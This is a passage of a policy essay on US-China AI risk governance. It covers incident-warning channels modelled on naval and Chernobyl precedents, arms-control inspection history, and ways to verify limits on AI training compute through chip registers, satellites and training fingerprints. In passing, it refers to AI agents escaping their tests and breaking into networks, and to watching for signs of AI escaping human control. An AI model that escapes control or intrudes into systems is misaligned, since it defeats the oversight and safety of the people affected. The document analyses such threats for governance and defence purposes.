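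Naval officers ran these meetings and went through the year's incidents case by case, largely out of public view. They could agree that a particular captain had behaved badly without either government having to admit it. By one common estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 soon after the agreement. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of that fall. But the meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much of the rest of the relationship had collapsed.

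Washington and Beijing have a partial equivalent in the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. It provided for meetings but set no rules of conduct, which the two militaries added only in 2014 in a non-binding text. China suspended the meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. They resumed 20 months later and have taken place twice a year since. The latest session was held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the same week that Trump and Xi met. It reviewed the past year's compliance with the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI channel lacks this kind of review.

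*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that a standing body define incidents, share routine information, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The paper also proposes changing existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that collides with a ship.

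The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, also emphasises contact before an emergency. Its response to the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), calls for regular talks. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American specialists presented the institute's "Indications & Warning" method in Shanghai and Beijing that April. Intelligence agencies have long chosen in advance which signs would suggest a coming attack and then watched for them. The institute applies this method to AI systems escaping human control. If both countries watched for the same signs, a warning could go out before an agent had broken into anything.

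The two countries' military talks show how long even a promised text can take. In November, their armed forces were still working on the accident-prevention memorandum of understanding that Beijing revealed after Xi's September visit. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that month that progress had been slow and that Trump administration officials held differing views, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

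### The treaty after Chernobyl

A disaster can speed this up considerably. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other governments. Two days later, instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and Swedish diplomats started asking questions. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. They opened it for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed on the first day and later ratified it or gave equivalent consent. The United States, Russia and China therefore have a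 binding duty to warn others about one kind of technological accident.

The convention settles most of the points the AI texts leave open. A state must notify others "forthwith" of an accident at a civilian or military nuclear facility if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, the likely cause and the weather, and must answer requests for more information. Every party must name a contact point available at all hours. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

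The drafters could work quickly partly because the IAEA had issued non-binding guidelines in 1985 on which releases to report and what information to give. Governments had largely ignored them, but after Chernobyl they were able to turn much of the guidelines into treaty language over a summer. That is a strong practical reason to write detailed terms for the AI channel now, even if neither government will accept a legal duty yet.

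The precedent has limits. Other countries could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, whereas an AI accident might leave no trace that identified its source. The Soviet Union had also already suffered the embarrassment that secrecy was meant to avoid. Even a binding duty to report doesn't guarantee a warning. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied this, and no government ever reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the convention may not have required a report.

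Ruhl suggests using a 1971 agreement as a model, one that was reached without a disaster to prompt it. Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of some missile launches. Ruhl argues that an AI version could require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. The accident clause would be much easier to accept than the advance notices, which would reveal a state's plans to its rival.

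### Secrets and deception

A warning can reveal more than its sender intends. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had broken into a port, it would also reveal what the model could do and that the port's software had a flaw, which might exist in thousands of other places. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required technology suppliers to report newly discovered software flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers suspect that China's intelligence services use some of these flaws for hacking. Officials in Beijing have equal reason to suspect the National Security Agency of doing the same with flaws it learns about.

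Most of the information a recipient urgently needs is less sensitive. The recipient can protect itself if it knows when the incident began, which systems the agent touched, which internet addresses it used and whether its operators have stopped it. It doesn't need the model's weights or training methods. Similarly, a state reporting a reactor accident has to describe the release of radioactive material but not the reactor's design. Elmgren and Koh would restrict the channel to technical facts, excluding intelligence and arguments about blame. If a software flaw is widespread, the sender could get the software's maker to fix it before describing it in detail, unless the delay put lives at risk. Some sensitive information would still leak, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects such information.

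More seriously, a government could attack on purpose and then use the channel to call it an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that researcher Christopher LaRoche has asked how either side would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Governments have lied through private channels before. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who regularly passed messages to Robert Kennedy, relayed assurances that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, perhaps without knowing they were false.

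A warning is more believable if sending it would undermine a real attack. A government conducting an attack could easily claim it was an accident, but it would be reluctant to list the addresses its agent is using, because the recipient could then block the agent at once. Even a recipient that doubts the warning can block the addresses, keep its forces on alert and compare the message with its own logs. Without a channel, it would face the same possible attack with less information. The recipient would later want proof of what the model did and who instructed it, which is a harder technical problem.

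A government could also use false warnings as a weapon, for example to frighten the other side into shutting down a harbour or a power grid. The rules should therefore explicitly leave the recipient free to decide what to do. A government that misused the channel in this way would probably get away with it once, but the other side would then ignore its next genuine warning.

Suspicion of the other side's motives may do more damage than lies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). At Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical, according to people who attended. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, worries instead that dialogue could "drift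 toward global governance". A narrow incident channel should be acceptable to both sides because it would not limit either side's models.

The exchange may not stay balanced. Most of the publicly known cases of agents escaping their tests involve American companies, partly because those companies disclose them. If Washington kept sending warnings and Beijing never sent one, members of Congress would soon ask whether Chinese laboratories had no accidents or whether their government was hiding them. Exchanging the routine lists on fixed dates would at least show early on if China was reporting nothing, while the incidents in question were still minor intrusions and nobody had to decide within minutes what the silence meant.

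## How unratified commitments have been inspected

A government that distrusted the other side's incident reports would want to inspect for itself, and states have accepted serious outside monitoring without a ratified treaty. European armies inspected each other's exercises under a political commitment, UN inspectors checked Iran's compliance with a nuclear deal that nobody had signed, and a worldwide sensor network monitors for nuclear tests under a treaty that has never entered into force. In 1991, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union promised large nuclear withdrawals with no inspection, and the United States and Russia still dispute whether Russia kept its word.

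### The Stockholm Document

Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states gave 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. They could choose whether to invite observers, and in the Soviet Union the notice rule applied only within 250 kilometres of its European borders. A conference to strengthen these rules opened in Stockholm in January 1984. Participants spent 18 months arguing over whether to adopt practical measures or general declarations, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. The Soviet Union did not indicate that it would accept on-site inspection until late summer 1986, and the 35 governments adopted the Stockholm Document that September.

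The document covered all of Europe as far as the Ural Mountains. Its requirements increased with the size of the military activity, and the thresholds were lower for amphibious and parachute landings.

| Troops involved | What the state had to do |
|---|---|
| At least 13,000, or 300 tanks | Notify all the other states 42 days ahead |
| At least 17,000 | Invite observers from all the other states |
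| More than 40,000 | Announce the activity by 15 November of the previous year |
| More than 75,000 | Announce it by 15 November two years before |

The inspectors' authority came from the OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), which the governments described as "politically binding". Each government had agreed in advance to admit inspectors from any other that doubted its compliance. The inspecting state had to give reasons, but a dispute about them could not delay the visit. The receiving state had to reply within 24 hours of the request and let the team in within 36.

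A team of up to four then had 48 hours to survey the area by land, by air or both, with its own maps, cameras and binoculars. It could not enter restricted sites, ships, vehicles or aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that negotiators spent many hours making sure a Soviet aircraft would fly American inspectors exactly where they wanted to go. They agreed that one inspector could check the navigation instruments at any time during the flight.

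States could not refuse inspections, except that none had to accept more than three a year, or more than one a year from the same country. The United States could therefore demand no more than one inspection of Soviet territory a year.

The United States first carried out an inspection under the Stockholm accord in 1987. Moscow had announced that an exercise near Minsk, in Soviet Belarus, would involve 15,000 troops, too few to require observers. American intelligence analysts suspected there were more, because the exercise included parts of both a tank division and a motorised rifle division. Four US Army officers spent two days touring the area by jeep and helicopter. They were not allowed into command posts, but saw enough to conclude that the exercise was no larger than Moscow had said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987).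 The Soviet Union later inspected an exercise in Turkey.

A West German officer told the newspaper that NATO had learned little new about Warsaw Pact forces, but that it mattered more to him that the Soviet Union had carried out the terms without argument. That December, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had much more intrusive inspections. The Stockholm agreement was probably useful practice for that treaty, but both owed more to Gorbachev's wider change of policy than to each other.

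### The Vienna Document today

The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm Document in 1990 and is also politically binding. It added yearly exchanges of data on forces and budgets, and visits to check the data. The current version, from 2011, requires states to give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and to allow observers at exercises with at least 13,000 troops. States still have to accept up to three inspections a year, according to the OSCE.

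Both documents have a loophole for exercises that a government orders without warning its own troops. The government need not notify other states until the exercise starts, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. Russia held many large surprise exercises in the 2010s. It also declared troop numbers just below the thresholds. Russia and Belarus said their Zapad exercise in 2017 would involve 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number that would have required observers, while several NATO governments estimated that it involved tens of thousands.

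The Vienna Document failed its most important test in early 2022. On 26 January, Russia told the other OSCE states that its exercise with Belarus was too small to require notification, but NATO expected some 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus. According to a British diplomat's statement, *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (Narayan, 2026), Russia missed all the required meetings when other states used the document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

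Russia had already suspended implementation of the Vienna Document that January, citing the pandemic, and withdrew permanently from March. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) adds that Armenia and Azerbaijan implement the document only partly, and that Russia has blocked the usual five-yearly update since 2016. In 2019 Russia rejected a modernisation package from 34 states.

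Most of the other members still use the system. According to Fearon's *Report to the 31st Ministerial Council* (2024), OSCE states carried out more than 100 verification activities in 2024, though this figure includes inspections under a separate arms-control agreement for the Balkans. According to the OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), some governments now withhold their military data altogether or share it only with selected states, and one state, which the report does not name, regularly blocked meetings of the forum that oversees the system. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general proposed replacing exchanges of historical data with a continuously updated shared picture of military activity.

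Moscow accepted inspections under these two political commitments for about 35 years, more than twice as long as New START lasted. But the inspections stopped where they mattered most and continued mainly among states with little reason to fear one another.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The nuclear deal with Iran had far stronger inspections. Iran reached it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. It was an unsigned political commitment. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran promised to:

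- enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years;
- enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, when weapons normally need about 90 per cent;
- hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, in the form of a gas compound or its equivalent, for 15 years;
- remove the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons.

The IAEA carried out the inspections under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. It already had inspectors in Iran under a binding 1974 safeguards agreement, which Iran had to accept as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified. The deal added checks beyond both, including 20 years of monitoring centrifuge production and 25 years of monitoring uranium from the mills. On 20 July 2015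 the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and asked the IAEA to verify it.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and monitor them with cameras, seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. If inspectors asked to visit a suspected undeclared site, Iran could object, but the dispute had to be settled within 24 days. Five votes on an eight-member commission were enough to settle it, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

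Iran could clear equipment from a site in 24 days, as critics said, but uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, that Iran had apparently emptied the year before.

The IAEA's regular reports showed Iran keeping to the deal's main limits from January 2016, when they took effect, until mid-2019. Twice in 2016, Iran slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and shipped the excess abroad. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting among other things that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then abandoned them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring measures.

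By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. On 12 June the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

The Iran nuclear deal's penalty, known as snapback, still worked ten years after the Security Council approved it. A participant could tell the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which won only 4 of the Council's 15 votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time. Iran, Russia and China rejected their return as unlawful.

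Snapback could punish only Iran, so when the United States broke the deal, the other participants could not impose a comparable penalty. Iran's main remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. American and Chinese negotiators could not copy this arrangement, since neither government would agree to be the only one at risk.

### The test-ban treaty's sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

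The drafters wanted the monitoring system ready by the day the treaty took effect, so in November 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna through a resolution, which did not need ratification. The commission was meant to be temporary, but it has a permanent staff and has spent three decades building and running the system.

The complete network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these facilities are working. Of the stations, 170 measure ground vibrations, 11 detect sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. China hosts 11 of the stations. Agreements with the host countries give the commission access to its equipment, and all the signatories can receive the data.

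The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place when the network was only partly built, but 22 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. The network was able to monitor these tests even though North Korea has never signed the treaty or admitted inspectors under it.

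Smaller explosions are harder to identify. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The commission said its stations had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but that they were too weak for it to determine the cause from its data. For now, the commission can only monitor from a distance. Inspectors could search the site if the treaty were in force and 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approved.

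### The 1991 nuclear initiatives

President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. He also promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons, those for use on or near a battlefield, from surface ships and attack submarines. A coup had failed in Moscow a month earlier, and American officials feared that breakaway republics would gain control of thousands of Soviet warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, announced similar steps on 5 October. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

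The two governments made these pledges in parallel speeches and did not negotiate a treaty or allow inspections. Both withdrew weapons quickly. All the Soviet tactical warheads in other republics had moved to Russia by May 1992, and two months later Bush said the American withdrawals were complete. The United States destroyed its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads over the following decade, but it kept some nuclear bombs in Europe.

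It is much less clear how many warheads Russia destroyed. Yeltsin had promised to eliminate all warheads for artillery, short-range ground missiles and mines, a third of those for naval weapons, and half of those for air-defence missiles and tactical aircraft. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments, and the United States has repeated the accusation since, particularly about the ground forces. Russia has replied that its pledges were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The US government believes Russia now has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, but this estimate cannot show whether Russia kept its promises, because Russia never declared how many it had in 1991. Outside estimates for that year range from about 15,000 to more than 21,000.

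The 1991 initiatives succeeded in their main purpose without any inspectors. Both leaders urgently wanted the warheads out of unstable places, so neither had much reason to cheat. The dispute is about what Russia did after the emergency had passed.

### What made inspection possible

Four things helped inspectors in these cases, and the Iran deal had all of them: an existing inspectorate, countable objects, a legal basis borrowed from another instrument, and a benefit that a violator would lose.

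| Case | Who did the checking | What they could count | Legal basis | What a violator would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Document | Officers from the other states | Troops and tanks | None for the visits; an existing treaty defined the inspectors' immunities | The right to inspect others |
| Iran deal | The IAEA | Centrifuges and kilograms of uranium | The 1974 safeguards agreement and Resolution 2231 | Relief from sanctions |
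| Test-ban network | A new commission | Explosions | The signatories' resolution and agreements with host countries | Nothing automatically |
| 1991 initiatives | Nobody | Warheads, but neither side declared a full total | None | The other side's restraint |

The Stockholm Document shows that not all four are necessary. It had no permanent inspectorate and no binding mandate, but it worked because every army had officers who could recognise a tank division and each government wanted to see the other side's exercises. All three monitored cases did, however, involve something that could be counted.

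### Applying the conditions to AI

AI has no comparable inspectorate. The British and American testing institutes rely on developers' cooperation and have no right to enter a foreign laboratory. The Stockholm method would avoid this problem by letting each government send its own specialists. But four engineers would have a harder job than the four officers near Minsk, because a data centre looks much the same to someone walking through it whether its computers are being used to train a dangerous model or to run a film recommendation service.

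Some AI promises concern things that inspectors can count. Chips and large data centres are physical and fairly hard to hide, so a limit on computing power could resemble a limit on centrifuges. The two governments would have to declare their stocks at the start, or they would repeat the 1991 dispute over how much each had to begin with. They might next want to limit trained models, but a model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes, and inspectors cannot establish that they have seen every copy. Inspectors would be even less able to count the occasions on which a human took part in a military decision, as the Shenzhen understanding seems to require.

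Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He thinks states are unlikely to let rivals examine military AI software, because its weaknesses would reveal gaps in their defences. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to test such software reliably. He recommends measures based on hardware instead. He argues that if a country sends AI-guided drones to its border, its neighbours may care more about why than about how well the software works.

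This is a sensible way to reduce surprise, and Miotto limits his argument to conventional weapons such as tanks and aircraft. It would do little to verify a promise to keep weapons under human control. A software update could allow a drone that once needed an officer's approval to fire by itself, and an inspector who counted drones before and after the update would find no difference.

A legal basis for inspection is harder to find for AI than for nuclear programmes. The IAEA could ask Iran for more access because a treaty already gave it some. Neither the Council of Europe's AI convention nor the remit of China's new AI organisation provides for international inspectors. National regulators can examine some commercial AI systems under their own laws, but usually not military ones.

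Security Council resolutions don't need ratification, so the United States and China could jointly propose one that gave inspectors a mandate to visit agreed data centres. Once the mandate existed, either country could veto a resolution to end it early. That would make it somewhat harder to abandon than a promise between two presidents, though a government that wanted to stop could still refuse to admit inspectors. Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes, so the United States and China would have to satisfy them too before inspections could start.

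The condition that depends most on politics is that a country must have a benefit to lose if it breaks the commitment. Iran accepted inspectors because it badly wanted to sell oil and use foreign banks. The obvious offer to China would be American chips, which Washington could stop supplying if inspectors found a violation. But the chip rules of November 2026 restricted sales instead, and selling China more chips would also strengthen its ability to train the models covered by the commitment. China could offer critical minerals in return, but that would tie AI inspections even more closely to the trade war. Reciprocal access seems more realistic. Each government would see something it otherwise could not, and would lose that access if it denied the other access.

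Some AI promises may not need inspectors. Both governments want the incident channel to work, just as both wanted the outcome of the 1991 initiatives. If something alarmed them both, they could also quickly take parallel steps, such as disconnecting a type of agent from critical networks. Limits on training are much closer to the Iranian case because cheating is more tempting.

### An "IAEA for AI"

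Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI said in May 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. António Guterres said the following month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, if member states agreed to create one.

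The proposal's supporters can point out that the IAEA makes a rival's promises more believable. Most governments would see an American report that China was cheating, or a Chinese report about an American company, as self-serving. International inspectors can also learn to protect secrets. IAEA staff have worked for decades inside commercial enrichment plants whose owners don't want competitors to see their centrifuges.

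There is also some historical support for building the institution early. The IAEA began work in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. At first it mostly promoted civilian nuclear power and inspected a few facilities. When governments agreed on the treaty, they could assign the work to an existing inspectorate. An AI agency could similarly begin by training staff and measuring data centres on a voluntary basis. The test-ban commission is an even closer model, because the treaty's signatories gave it money and a technical job before the ban was legally binding on them.

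For the United States and China, the most important objection to copying the IAEA is that it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection, and the agency has never checked how many warheads they have. American and Russian inspectors did that themselves under New START and earlier treaties. An exact copy would therefore police everyone except the countries with the most dangerous technology, and governments in Brazil or Malaysia would have good reason to object.

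AI is also harder to measure than uranium. The IAEA compares how much material enters and leaves a plant, and a significant quantity missing from the books is a warning in itself. AI has no comparable unit of danger. The same amount of computing power might train a much more capable model this year than last year, so an agency would have to keep revising its computing threshold. The IAEA adapts slowly. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme partly at a site they had been visiting, but the agency's board did not approve the Additional Protocol in response until 1997.

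Even a perfect inspectorate could only report what it found. The IAEA's board refers serious cases to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a penalty against itself. The other government would still know from the inspectors' findings that it was time to respond.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive alternative in 2023. Their international organisation would check whether a country regulates its civilian AI developers properly, rather than inspect the developers itself. Member countries would refuse to import AI products from countries that failed this check, and might also withhold chips or other materials. This resembles peer evaluation by the Financial Action Task Force more than nuclear safeguards. It would suit civilian companies in many countries, but would not cover a secret military project.

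For limits between Washington and Beijing, a few reciprocal visits on the Stockholm model look more achievable than a global agency. The visits would not require a new headquarters, a vote by 190 governments or neutral staff with access to both countries' most valuable technology. A neutral inspectorate would become more useful once the limits also covered data centres in third countries, because neither government would want the other's officials to be the only ones with access.

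## What could be checked about AI

Engineers on a reciprocal visit to a data centre would need to look for different things depending on which promise they were checking. The table covers four promises that the United States and China have made or might plausibly discuss.

| Promise | Evidence that would support it | What could still go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Humans take part in military decisions | Published doctrine, exercises, demonstrations of weapons | A weapon fires without approval in combat |
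| Each side warns the other of serious AI incidents | Company logs, and traces in the victim's own network | An incident leaves no trace outside the company |
| Developers test models before release | Dated test reports, and repeat tests on the released model | A company uses a dangerous model internally |
| Nobody trains a model above an agreed size | Power use, chip records, recomputed samples of declared training | Someone trains a model on chips that nobody declared |

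To prove that the other side failed to send an incident warning, a government must learn of the incident another way, such as from its own network logs or a company employee, and find that the other side already knew.

### Human control of weapons

The promise Bessent described after Shenzhen is the hardest of the four to check, because a weapon that can run with or without a human decision looks the same either way. Even a record of approvals wouldn't prove that a person had made each decision. An officer who approves 50 targets in ten minutes has an average of 12 seconds for each, and may be pressing a button without judging anything.

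The methods researchers have designed for checking large AI models are little help with drones, because they rely on accounting for thousands of chips in data centres, and a drone's software can run on a small computer inside the drone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses.

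Governments could still exchange partial evidence, such as published doctrine, which shows what an army tells its officers to do. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If China published a comparable text, other governments could check China's conduct against it, though secret orders might allow exceptions.

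Observers at an exercise could see who gives orders to fire and how long that takes. If drones kept choosing new targets while their radio links were jammed, no distant operator could be approving each shot. But an army can behave differently when foreigners are watching. A demonstration could show that a weapon has an approval step, and perhaps that removing the step would take a workshop several days, but not that nobody would remove it in wartime.

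Neither government is likely to let observers near its nuclear command system, where human control matters most. Whether that part of the promise is kept will probably depend on each leader's own wish not to let software start a nuclear war.

### The size of a training run

A limit on training is much easier to check, because training a large model takes a great deal of hardware. Suppose that a company wants to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds. Each of its chips does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, roughly 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The company then needs

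10²⁶ ÷ (7.776 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes.

Researchers disagree widely about where a limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Four set firm ceilings on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table applies the same arithmetic to that range and uses the paper's estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts.

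| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Could satellites reliably find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | No |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | No |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Yes, unless someone hides it well |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | Yes |

A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer. Over a full year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which is close to the point where satellite detection becomes unreliable. A ceiling on training compute low enough to reassure people who fear superintelligence may therefore be too low to verify by satellite.

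### Finding data centres

Cooling equipment reveals large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that on the roofs of hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from a single experiment with software that classifies satellite images. The software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, though intelligence agencies may do better.

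Satellites can observe a country without its permission, and they reveal little that its government could reasonably call secret. Electricity records are more intrusive, because a utility has to hand over data on its customers. They show which sites draw a large, steady load day and night, as AI data centres do, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that in 2023 the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a manageable number to investigate, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

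These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal one with 10,000 chips and possibly one with 100,000, though the larger would be difficult. Satellites and electricity bills cannot show what a known data centre is doing.

### Counting chips

A register of AI chips would help find hidden sites by showing how many chips are missing. Officials would record each chip when it left the factory and update the entry whenever it changed hands. This is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the specialised memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory would be technically sufficient today,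 but they don't address whether governments and companies would accept it.

A register of AI chips would need China's acceptance, because China is building its own supply chain. Huawei is expected to produce 1.6 million AI chips this year, and China's total supply from its own companies could reach 3.5 million, about 1 million of them made overseas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A register that left out Chinese factories would miss most of these chips. Including the factories would show Washington how fast China was catching up, which Beijing may consider a military secret.

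Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips is about 30 times as many as the run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, although nobody has shown that the missing chips are in one place or under one owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The sites found in Epoch's separate survey of large data centres hold only 15 per cent of the world's chips.

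### Checking a declared training run

Developers could declare their large training runs, and inspectors could then check a random sample of the records. If 5 per cent of the records are false, the chance that 60 randomly chosen records are all genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 1 per cent are false, that chance falls to 45 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half, the chance in the first case falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

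By the earlier repeated-game calculation, even 45 per cent would deter a government with only a modest temptation to cheat. But the sample is drawn only from submitted records, so it can't reveal undeclared sites, however many records inspectors check.

The hard part is recognising a false record. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method on which much later work builds. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. The method has five steps:

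1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses its work and stores a fingerprint of the part of the AI model then in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the original.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data in order, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints.
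4. The developer produces the training record that matches each fingerprint.
5. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the run, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking that they arrive close to the next.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. The results also never match exactly, because small differences between chips accumulate, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error. To protect trade secrets, they would do this work on an isolated computer that both sides trust and leave with only the verdict.

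The number of chips to inspect follows from the same arithmetic as the 60 records. If a share *x* of all chips took part in a run, and each of those holds a useful fingerprint with probability *h*, inspectors who want to catch the run with probability *p* must examine

n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − xh) chips.

Shavit imagined a world with 10 million AI chips, each about three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days would use about 1,300 of them, or 0.013 per cent. If each chip stored a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips used in the run would hold at least one. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, inspectors would need to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, while the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

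The world now has twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which doubles the inspection work. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ would then cut that work to a tenth, which would require about 46 inspectors. Even if the number needed were several times higher, labour would not be the main obstacle.

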